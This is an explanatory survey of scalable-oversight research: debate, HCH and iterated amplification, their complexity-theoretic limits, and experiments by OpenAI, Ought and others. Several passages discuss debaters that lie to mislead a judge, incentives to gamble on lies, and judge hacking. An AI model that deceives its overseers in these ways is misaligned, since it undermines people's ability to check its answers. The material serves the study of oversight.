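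Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her seven between the lower and upper halves, and says four and three. Bob challenges the upper half, which really contains two. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. After two more rounds she has claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. Doubling the range adds only one round.

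With a single adviser, a judge who may ask a series of random questions can go beyond NP and also decide everything in PSPACE. This is the theorem IP = PSPACE. A second debater is still useful because the theorem's proof does not relativize, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026), so it can fail when the judge consults a black box. Human judgment is such a black box, since nobody can write it out as a formula. The halving argument still works with a black box, because the judge consults it only about the step in dispute. Later theoretical papers model human judgment this way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the disputed computation stands for a plan written in ordinary language, some steps of which require a human judgment, and the aim is a protocol that needs few of these judgments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses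 the same framework.

Debate's advantage over a single statement also depends on PSPACE being larger than NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the two were equal, a judge could decide from one well-chosen statement anything that a debate could decide. According to Computational Complexity, even the question of whether P and NP differ was still open in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had solved hundreds of other open problems.

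The 2018 result also leaves open how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the length of the question. For any function that a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. Suppose Alice writes down the value at every gate and Bob names one gate where she went wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and its two inputs and output, which take three more. For a billion gates, the total is about 33 bits, but the judge learns the truth from them only if Bob can find the faulty gate.

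### The classes for HCH and for Debate

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out how other proposals compare on this measure. A proposal reaches a class if the human can follow some strategy under which a perfectly trained model answers every problem in the class correctly, whether or not the human could check the answers. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which corrects an earlier list of his, includes these results:

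| Proposal | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person without help | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A "yes" has a proof checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | Solvable by any program that always finishes |

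In cross-examination, a debater may question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the argument. Strong HCH can solve the largest class of problems because pointers let Hugh work with texts far too long for him to read.

Weak HCH's apparent advantage over Debate in the table depends on how deep the tree may go. In the proof, Hugh finds out what a program did at step *i* by asking what it had done by step *i* − 1. Each question is short, because even a number as large as 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits, but the chain of questions goes back through every step, so the tree may need 2³⁰⁰ levels. Irving and colleagues allow amplification only polynomially many levels, and it then reaches PSPACE, just as Debate does. Nobody can build the deeper tree, so the table is no reason for a developer to prefer HCH.

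Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies and don't expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. The results do show that the judge's limits need not be what limits the system. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges are good enough for that.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The only full experiment in the 2018 paper uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge is a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. The debaters see the whole image. One claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing a pixel to the judge. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The judge then decides which of the two digits is more likely.

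Irving and colleagues used a search program instead of trained debaters. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and scored them with the judge, which comes close to perfect play against that judge. To make the test strict, they played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

| Percentage of images judged correctly | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
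|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar may change its claim | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar commits to one digit | 85.2 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to one digit produced most of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. An honest debater who knows the rival claim is "8" can choose pixels that distinguish the true digit from an 8. Without that commitment, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine other digits.

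The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence against an 8 would be a black pixel where an 8 has ink, but the honest debater wasn't allowed to reveal one. Small choices about which evidence to allow can therefore determine which lies succeed.

The experiment supports the central claim for this game. It provides little evidence about training, because the debaters weren't trained to debate, or about debate in language, because nobody could make a false statement about the evidence. It also had no condition in which one debater chose all the pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent and how much came from having someone who had seen the image choose the pixels.

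Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. Bob can win by revealing it if he knows she is wrong, so by leaving it hidden he in effect admits that she is right. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game. Irving and colleagues left formal tests to later work.

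### What the rules leave to the builder

A team that wants to train debaters on language has to set many of the game's rules itself, including the order of turns. Moving second was an advantage in the digit game. With six pixels and a liar that had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides make their statements simultaneously, running a second debate with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go. They don't choose among these, and each has a drawback. Running a second debate, for example, doubles the judge's reading.

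Who picks the sides is even less settled. In the game as defined, debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the true one, so neither has to lie. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to lie. Some readers assume the trained system should work this way too. For example, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski assumes in his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the second player in ordinary Debate is supposed to find a plausible lie. If a team lets both debaters give the same answer, it must decide how the judge picks a winner.

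Irving and colleagues' sample instruction to the judge is that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". They also say judges should punish statements that the opponent shows to be misleading, and reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. If judges reward that argument too readily, every debate will end with "nobody can know". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance can be only partly measured. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives firmer rules. A debater who changes the subject when challenged loses at once, and whoever is right about the last point in dispute wins the debate.

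The paper doesn't say how many turns a debate should have, but it suggests testing this by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If their opinion is still shifting back and forth at the end, the debate was too short or the method isn't working on that question. A builder must also choose between a win or loss and a graded score. A debater who is behind and cares only about winning has reason to gamble, perhaps on a subtle argument but perhaps on a lie. A graded score discourages this but makes the judge's task harder.

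### One path through the tree

A debate can be seen as one path through the tree of questions that HCH would work through in full. Suppose the question is whether the 1,000-page dam report contradicts itself. Alice says no. Bob quotes page 12, which says the spillway gates were replaced in 1998, and claims that a later passage disagrees. Alice denies this. Bob picks pages 801 to 900, then 831 to 840, then page 840, which describes the gates as original. After these three choices, the judge has one page to read and compare with the quotation. If Alice replies that page 840 refers only to the frames, the debate continues over what the sentence about the gates means.

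In HCH, 1,111 people had to do their jobs honestly and well, and somebody had to think of asking about the gates. In Debate, Bob looks for the contradiction because finding it wins him the game, and only the judge has to be honest. But a verdict of "no contradiction" is only as reliable as Bob's search. Nobody has read the other pages for the judge, so if Bob misses page 840, the judge will side with Alice.

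Like Debate, iterated amplification runs only part of the tree. According to Harth's guide, each training step covers one question and the sub-questions directly beneath it, while each debate follows a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. In amplification Hugh has to find a good way to split the question, whereas in Debate he only has to recognize one. In the comments on Demski's essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described this difference as two versions of factored cognition. The strong version, which HCH needs, is that a person can split any question he can't answer directly. The weak version, which Debate needs, is that a suitable split exists and a person can check each step of it. Debate also needs debaters strong enough to find that split.

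The difference can be large. A debater who knows why there are infinitely many primes can start by saying that, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it. Someone with school mathematics could follow the argument from there but might never think of starting that way. A tree of such people could still reach the proof after many false starts. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about depth. A debate over the best vacation needs only two statements if the judge can compare any two places, while a tree that compares 1,000 places in pairs needs about ten levels. They add that amplification would lose this disadvantage if developers trained a model to ask the sub-questions most likely to expose a wrong answer. That model would be an opponent, much like Bob.

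The arguments for safety differ more than the structures do. HCH relies on imitation, in the hope that a model that copies a decent person with decent helpers will also be decent. Debate relies on incentives and assumes no goodwill in the debaters, who tell the truth only if doing so helps them win. Both arguments weaken when training falls short of the ideal, since an HCH model may be an inexact copy and a debater may be close to the equilibrium but not at it. Irving and colleagues hope that such a debater would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading anyone, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

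### Debate without HCH as its standard

If Debate and HCH explore the same tree, one could justify Debate by showing that it approximates HCH. Demski doubts both that HCH is the right standard and that Debate approximates it, and offers a different justification in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. It assumes that whenever a proposal is bad, someone could explain why to a person, and Demski calls this explanation a defeater. A system trained to produce defeaters would also learn to produce convincing false ones, so Demski also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. Debate is then a way to find defeaters.

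Debate has less computing power under this argument than in the PSPACE proof. In that proof, the judge accepts claims about enormous computations as long as the opponent doesn't challenge them, which Demski finds a strange way for a person to behave. Demski's judge assesses each statement on its merits, so debate reaches only NP. Later turns correct the judge's mistakes about earlier ones but add no computing power.

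Demski also proposed dropping the zero-sum reward. The judge scores each statement as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems decisive, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores nothing. If the opponent will refute a false reply with probability *r*, that reply earns 1 − 2*r* points on average, so it benefits the debater only when *r* is below one half. With a penalty of 1, it would earn 1 − *r* on average, and a debater would gain by lying unless refutation was certain.

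Shah pointed out that the penalty also deters honest debaters. If Alice lies and Bob expects her to answer his honest refutation with another convincing lie, he scores better by conceding. And if every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski accepted that the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring. The justification by defeaters doesn't depend on the scoring, but it requires false replies to be harder to find than true ones, which is close to the central claim made in 2018. If NP proves too weak for the questions that matter, Demski suggested letting the judge start further debates about points that come up, with the previous generation of debaters arguing them. This would be a form of iterated amplification in which the judge gets help from debates instead of copies of a person.

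## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks

Five months after the digit game, which involved no trained debaters, Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop of iterated amplification on five small puzzles whose answers a computer can check. Earlier descriptions of the scheme had not specified how to do the amplify and distill steps, so they had to choose. For amplification, they had an expert, H, delegate sub-questions to X, the model being trained. H was a short hand-written program standing in for a person. For distillation, they used imitation.

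### Four processes at once

Instead of alternating the two steps in rounds, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. Draw a question. H asks X a sub-question, reads the reply and asks another. After a fixed number of these, H gives an answer. Record every step.
2. Train a second model, H′, on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. Draw many more questions and answer them in the same way, with H′ in place of H. Store each question with its answer.
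4. Train X to give the stored answers directly.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the problems. But its training has to continue as X improves, because H′ must respond to X's answers, which change from nonsense to mostly correct.

In these experiments, the loop could start from a random model. Readers of Cotra's outline had disagreed about whether this was possible. X's first replies were useless, but H could answer the simplest questions without them, and X learned to answer those first.

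Each question comes with a context, such as a complete table of a permutation. X reads the whole context, while H and H′ never do, much as Hugh can coordinate the check of the dam report without reading it. H can look up single facts by asking what the paper calls primitive questions. The answers to these are always correct, and they are the only information entering the loop that is guaranteed to be true.

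X learns from answers it supplied earlier, so a sudden change in X could destabilize its training. Christiano and colleagues therefore answered sub-questions with an average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 training batches. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable. The team also had X process each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

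### Applying a permutation 64 times

A permutation rearranges a set by sending each item to its own place. For example, a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 could send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, and 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 8 back to 4. The task is to find σ⁶⁴(1), which is where 1 ends up after applying σ 64 times. The training questions stopped at 63 applications, but 64 works the same way and halves evenly.

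H asks where 1 ends up after 32 applications, and X answers 5. H then asks where 5 ends up after 32 more, and X answers 7. So the answer is 7. Each of those questions splits in half in turn, and six halvings reach a single application, which H can look up:

| Question | From the starting number | From there |
|---|---|---|
| σ⁶⁴(1) = 7 | σ³²(1) = 5 | σ³²(5) = 7 |
| σ³²(1) = 5 | σ¹⁶(1) = 3 | σ¹⁶(3) = 5 |
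| σ¹⁶(1) = 3 | σ⁸(1) = 2 | σ⁸(2) = 3 |
| σ⁸(1) = 2 | σ⁴(1) = 7 | σ⁴(7) = 2 |
| σ⁴(1) = 7 | σ²(1) = 5 | σ²(5) = 7 |
| σ²(1) = 5 | σ(1) = 3 | σ(3) = 5 |

An odd power needs one extra look-up. For example, σ⁷(*x*) is σ applied to σ³(σ³(*x*)).

Splitting alone saves no work. Each halving turns one question into two, so the full tree ends in 64 look-ups, as many as following the permutation one step at a time. Distillation saves work because once X can compute σ³² of any number directly, σ⁶⁴ takes only two calls to X.

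X learns the powers in stages. H can work out squares and cubes (two and three applications) with look-ups alone, and X learns to give those answers directly. H can then use X to work out powers 4 to 7, which X learns next, followed by powers 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. X never receives a true answer for any of these powers.

This works only if the training questions include enough small powers. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose one of the five ranges at random before choosing a power, so that the model practiced each range equally. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, just over half the questions would have concerned powers of 32 or more, and only 3% would have been squares or cubes. For a realistic task, the developer would have to design a similar mix, covering every kind of sub-question that might come up as well as the questions of interest. The paper gives no method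 for doing this.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose X wrongly answers that σ¹⁶(3) is 8. H's rule cannot detect the mistake, so the loop stores σ³²(1) = 8 as a training answer. When someone asks for σ⁶⁴(1), H uses the 8 and asks X for σ³²(8). Even if X answers correctly, the result is 6 instead of 7, because 8 belongs to the other cycle.

Errors can build up quickly this way. A 64th power depends on 32 squares. If X is right about squares 99% of the time, and each later stage copies the answers it gets, mistakes included, the 64th power is right only about 72% of the time (0.99³²).

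In the experiment the losses were much smaller. Christiano and colleagues found that H′ and X together were only slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was at the level below. X always lagged a little behind the combined system it was imitating. One likely reason errors didn't build up is that the loop replaced each stored answer after about ten uses with one from a newer X. The look-ups at the bottom were always right, so corrections could spread upwards just as errors could.

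A loop without these features can fail. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small models on their own answers to steadily harder problems, without splitting the problems or discarding old answers. On mazes, wrong answers accumulated until training collapsed. When the researchers kept only the answers on which three separately trained models agreed, the models went from solving paths of 9 steps to paths of 30. On addition, the models memorized their past mistakes, but training still worked when the researchers deliberately inserted errors, up to a threshold. A team without an answer key would struggle to tell how close it was to that threshold.

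### The other four tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. The last column shows how often they called on H during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* applications? | Apply the permutation half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
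| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does the group containing this point have? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

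The shortest-path task differs from the permutation task because its sub-questions aren't always smaller than the original question. To find the first point on a route, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour, and keeps the closer of the two. When a question appears among its own sub-questions, the HCH equation can have more than one solution. The random neighbour can correct a bad answer here, because if it is closer than X's guess, H keeps it and X then learns it.

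All the tasks started with 8 items and grew to 64. The size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of the stored answers, excluding those where H had returned a question mark because the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. A real application would need a test like this one, which works without an answer key. But the test measures agreement with the loop's own answers, so a loop that had settled on wrong answers could also pass.

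### Nearly as good as true answers

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on true answers. Iterated amplification also learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Producing each stored answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of X and H′, but training used each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so this step didn't make training take longer.

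The model trained by amplification did slightly worse than one trained on true answers, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match that model with less information, not to beat it. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took at most 24,000 calls to H. At five minutes per call, a person could answer them in 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Writing ten million answers at the same rate would take more than 800,000 hours.

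The saving may be smaller on realistic tasks. H follows the same few rules every time, so H′ can learn them from a few thousand examples. A person splitting up questions about a transit system would split each one differently. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, but they argue that splitting a question will still be easier to learn than answering it.

### What a hand-written expert leaves untested

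The results show that the loop can be stable even though X keeps changing the answers it learns from, and that it can reach correct answers nobody gave it. Neither was certain beforehand. The results are no evidence for factored cognition, because Christiano and colleagues chose problems they already knew how to split. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. OpenAI wrote that using a real person would add complications and that it planned to do so later.

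The tasks did not involve human values either. In the transit example, someone has to decide how much disruption during construction is acceptable for a cheaper system, and the hope was that X would learn such judgments from how a person combines answers. Adding two sums in a wildcard search requires no such judgment. Christiano and colleagues also did not test training by approval, the version open to judge hacking, though they suspected that many important applications would use it.

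The comparison with true answers also shows that the model could learn all five tasks. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that this isn't guaranteed. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one go even from correct products, and in general no model can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. A team without known answers couldn't run the comparison, so if its model stopped improving, it would struggle to tell whether the splits were bad or the model was too weak. Evans and colleagues also note that each of the five problems splits into smaller problems of the same kind. A question about a transit system, by contrast, splits into questions about costs, routes and passengers, and one model would have to learn them all.

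Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how X reaches its answers. According to the paper, X's learned method will generally not mirror the splits used in training, and X may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This freedom is useful because working through all the pieces is often inefficient, but it also weakens the link to the safety argument for HCH, which relies on people reasoning in steps that other people can read.

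Other researchers can run the experiment, because Christiano published the code. *Usable implementation of IDA available* announced a version, modified in part by William Saunders, that needs little setup. The closest attempt to run the loop with language models and human decomposers is by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021). *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* calls their method an instance of iterated amplification, but they used a fixed algorithm to split the books and never trained a single model to go straight from a book to its summary. The company Deep Cogito says in its model card for *Cogito v1 preview* that it trained its language models by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the company has a model spend extra computation on finding better solutions and then trains the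 improved reasoning into the model, a loop that doesn't depend on a person splitting questions.

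## Splitting work among people and language models

The five puzzles came with rules for splitting every question. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought had people play the copies of Hugh to find out whether they could split questions without such rules.

### Ten minutes per person

In 2018 Ben Goldhaber, a contractor at Ought, built a web app called Relay, in which people worked on a problem one after another. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a programming window, and the next person had only the notes and code left there. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One puzzle on the site asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. According to Ought (2018), 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which they solved four.

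A relay is a chain rather than a tree, so it tests only whether many people thinking briefly can get as far as one person thinking for a long time, which is part of what HCH needs. It was also a weak test of that. The attempts totaled about 47 hours, an average of 70 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five attempts. Some participants could not have solved the problems alone either, so Ought couldn't say how many failures came from splitting the work. A comparison group of people working alone for 70 minutes would have helped.

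Participants needed several tries to learn to leave the problem in better shape for the next person instead of racing to solve it. Some inherited bugs from strangers. Restating the problem more simply, writing tests for finished parts, and keeping a list of next steps seemed to help. In a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a later account of the experiments, Goldhaber wrote that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

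Ought's other app, Mosaic, enforced the tree by showing each participant one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer it or pass parts of it on as new questions. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. The groups worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and solved only a few. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours.

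The definition of HCH gave Ought little help with running these sessions. A ninety-second time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. It had planned for human managers to assign the work, but this proved harder than expected, so it used software instead. Nobody settled whether participants should use leftover time in their budgets or return it. To save time, Ought also added "oracles", people with full background information who directly answered the sub-questions that were least useful for testing whether splitting up the work was effective.

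Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It thought the experiments had probably not reached the main difficulty.

### Judging answers in pieces

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing answers to interesting questions took enormous trees, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If a model can already produce good answers, a developer only needs a way to evaluate them. And when a model can't imitate its examples perfectly, it can learn from judgments which of its outputs are better, which it can't learn from the examples alone.

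A typical question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was too few to read the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave rival answers, one honestly and one to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers to it in the same way, until some judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could make any argument they liked, but they couldn't misquote the review.

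More than 60 people together spent over 150 hours a week on these experiments, and Ought still couldn't show that the judges reliably picked the honest answer. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of those that emerged worked only for this particular game. Careless mistakes also decided some outcomes, so Ought began giving the same sub-question to several people and taking a vote, which made the trees even larger. One tree grew to 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought responded with a version close to Debate, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single branch and conceded the rest.

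A smaller task gave a more encouraging result. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Judgments of the main claim alone were no better than chance. Combining people's judgments of the separate steps did better, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation, but this caught only some of the bad arguments. The participants also had an easier job than Hugh, since somebody had already divided the argument into steps. The result supports the weak version of factored cognition, that people can check a split, but provides little evidence about whether they can come up with one.

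### Summarizing a novel from the bottom up

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, whose team Christiano helped to manage, avoided the problem of finding a split by choosing a task for which one rule always works, summarizing books. They cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, because their model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The model summarized each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, then groups of up to eight of the results, until one summary remained. An average book produced about 200 passages and three further levels. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far.

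Workers gave feedback on one node of this tree at a time. A worker received the same text as the model, either a passage or a series of summaries, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. The researchers trained the model to imitate the written summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to the choices. They rewarded each node separately and passed no reward up or down the tree.

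Splitting the work saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a worker more than 12 hours and summarizing it another hour, over 50 times as long as a single node took. In the time spent on about 100,000 judgments of nodes, workers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two workers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher than these, but the average human score was much higher.

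Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries of individual nodes, because mistakes accumulated on the way up the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Workers higher in the tree had no way to catch such an error, because they judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it. Wu and colleagues wanted to let them consult the book but decided against it, because it would have complicated the work and their models couldn't take in enough text to do the same.

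Other information was lost without anyone making a mistake. The tree reduces roughly 120,000 tokens to at most 384, and whoever summarizes an early chapter can't know what will matter later. A clue in a mystery novel may look unimportant until the last chapter. Small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor to keep, although together they are a main theme of the book. Many of the finished summaries read like lists of events.

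More training at the higher levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book's tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree, and the last large model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why. They did find that workers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so feedback was least reliable near the top of the tree, where it was most needed.

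Current models can read an entire novel at once, so the original reason for this tree no longer applies. Wu and colleagues' method of collecting feedback is still relevant, because a person needs 12 hours to check a summary against the book.

### Repairing a program step by step

By 2023 Ought had replaced its human participants with language models and kept people as the designers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described how they improved the answers that Elicit, Ought's research assistant, gave to questions about scientific papers. The starting program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and then an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, answered from it.

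The developers ran the program on papers for which they had correct answers. When an answer was wrong, they used a tool that recorded the input and output of every step to find the one that had failed. They then split that step further, reworded its instructions or gave it more text, and ran the program again. The final accuracies come from papers held back for testing:

| Question | Test cases | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
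|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

The placebo question shows how the repairs worked. The first program got 14 trials wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the program's first step had missed the paragraph where this was clearest. The developers wrote a split that followed their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe what each group received, decide whether any of it looked like a placebo, and check whether participants could tell. They also had the model look for evidence of a placebo in every paragraph, and combined the answers. According to the records, almost all the improvement came from this second approach. A keyword search that looked for phrases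 like "open-label" and then for "placebo" was right 94% of the time, but only 10% of the time when the task was to describe the placebo.

So the split that most resembled expert reasoning contributed almost nothing. Only some of the gains in the table came from splitting. On the question about keeping to the treatment, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model worked examples of good answers raised it to 70%. On the language-processing papers, examples accounted for 14 of the 31 points gained.

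Reppert and colleagues say that splitting the work mostly helped the model handle long texts, which is no longer much of a problem for newer models. Recording each step is still useful because it lets a person see which one failed. But the developers always had the correct answer, so they knew when something had failed.

### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested a different kind of recursion with 32 university graduates. Some participants answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these responses, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others then read two critiques along with the responses and did the same. Two of the five tasks had a third level of critique. Each task had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

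Reading other people's critiques takes effort too, so the fair comparison is with a vote among simpler judgments that together cost about as much. The last column gives the best such vote for the third level:

| Percentage correct | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level | Best vote at similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
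| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 63.3 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the advantage disappeared when effort was equal. On mathematics, the third level beat the best vote by less than two questions out of 64. Across all five tasks, a critique of critiques beat a vote among first-level critiques by zero to four percentage points. The results fit the idea that a critique is easier to judge than to write, but with so few questions they are far from establishing it.

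The researchers then had the same people oversee language models on questions too hard for most of the participants. Working alone, the participants got 44% right in mathematics and 34% in English. The larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 63% and 66%. After reading two of its answers, the participants reached 69% and 67%, slightly better than the model. When they also read two of its critiques, they reached 70% in mathematics but fell to 64% in English. Adding a further level of model-written critiques lowered their accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model. Models that critiqued their own answers without any human also gained little in most cases.

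This design tests recursion without testing factored cognition. Everyone sees the whole question and reads everything written so far, so the amount to read grows with each level, unlike in HCH. Wen and colleagues consider their method closer to Debate than to splitting tasks, because it follows disagreements downward and doesn't require anyone to solve every part. But their critics may reject both sides, unlike a judge in Debate.

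### Is finding the split the hard part?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that splitting problems fails in practice because finding a good split is the hard part. Listing a project's sub-goals is easy, but a useful split needs pieces that people can work on while knowing little about the others, and finding those may take most of the understanding needed to solve the problem. Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets. But a safety strategy based on splitting needs nearly every sub-problem to split, and their sub-problems in turn, and a single one that doesn't can ruin the whole plan. A test of whether 100 people can match one expert also has to give each person only a small piece, so that no one member can do all the work.

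His evidence came from Ought's relay experiments and from human organizations. HCH consists of people, or of models that imitate people, so he expects it to have the same problems as a large bureaucracy. Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought this was overstated. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organizations to members who want different things, whereas copies of one person have the same aims. The tree can also devote unlimited labour to coordination.

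Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where coordination was still a problem, even though people mostly did share a goal. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another and meant well, but they didn't know how much each activity mattered to the others, so they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They stopped only when they put a price on infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves. Wentworth also worried that the messages that spread through a large tree would be the ones people are most inclined to pass on, true or not, much like the "virus" that Christiano had considered.

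None of this evidence is conclusive. Startups can't make a thousand copies of their best employee, and four solved problems out of 40 mean little when each problem got 70 minutes and nobody measured how people did alone. Still, Wentworth's point about generality doesn't depend on these cases, and Ought's results give no reason to reject it. Both Ought's participants and its staff found it difficult to find good ways to split questions.

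One defender of iterated amplification said he had never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without further tricks. Ought had planned much larger trees, with software reusing earlier work and models doing some of the splitting. In his view, Ought chose experiments whose success would have supported an argument for safety, but whose failure was never meant to refute factored cognition. This defence of Ought is reasonable, but if small trees are expected to fail and nobody can afford large ones made of people, experiments with people can't settle whether factored cognition works.

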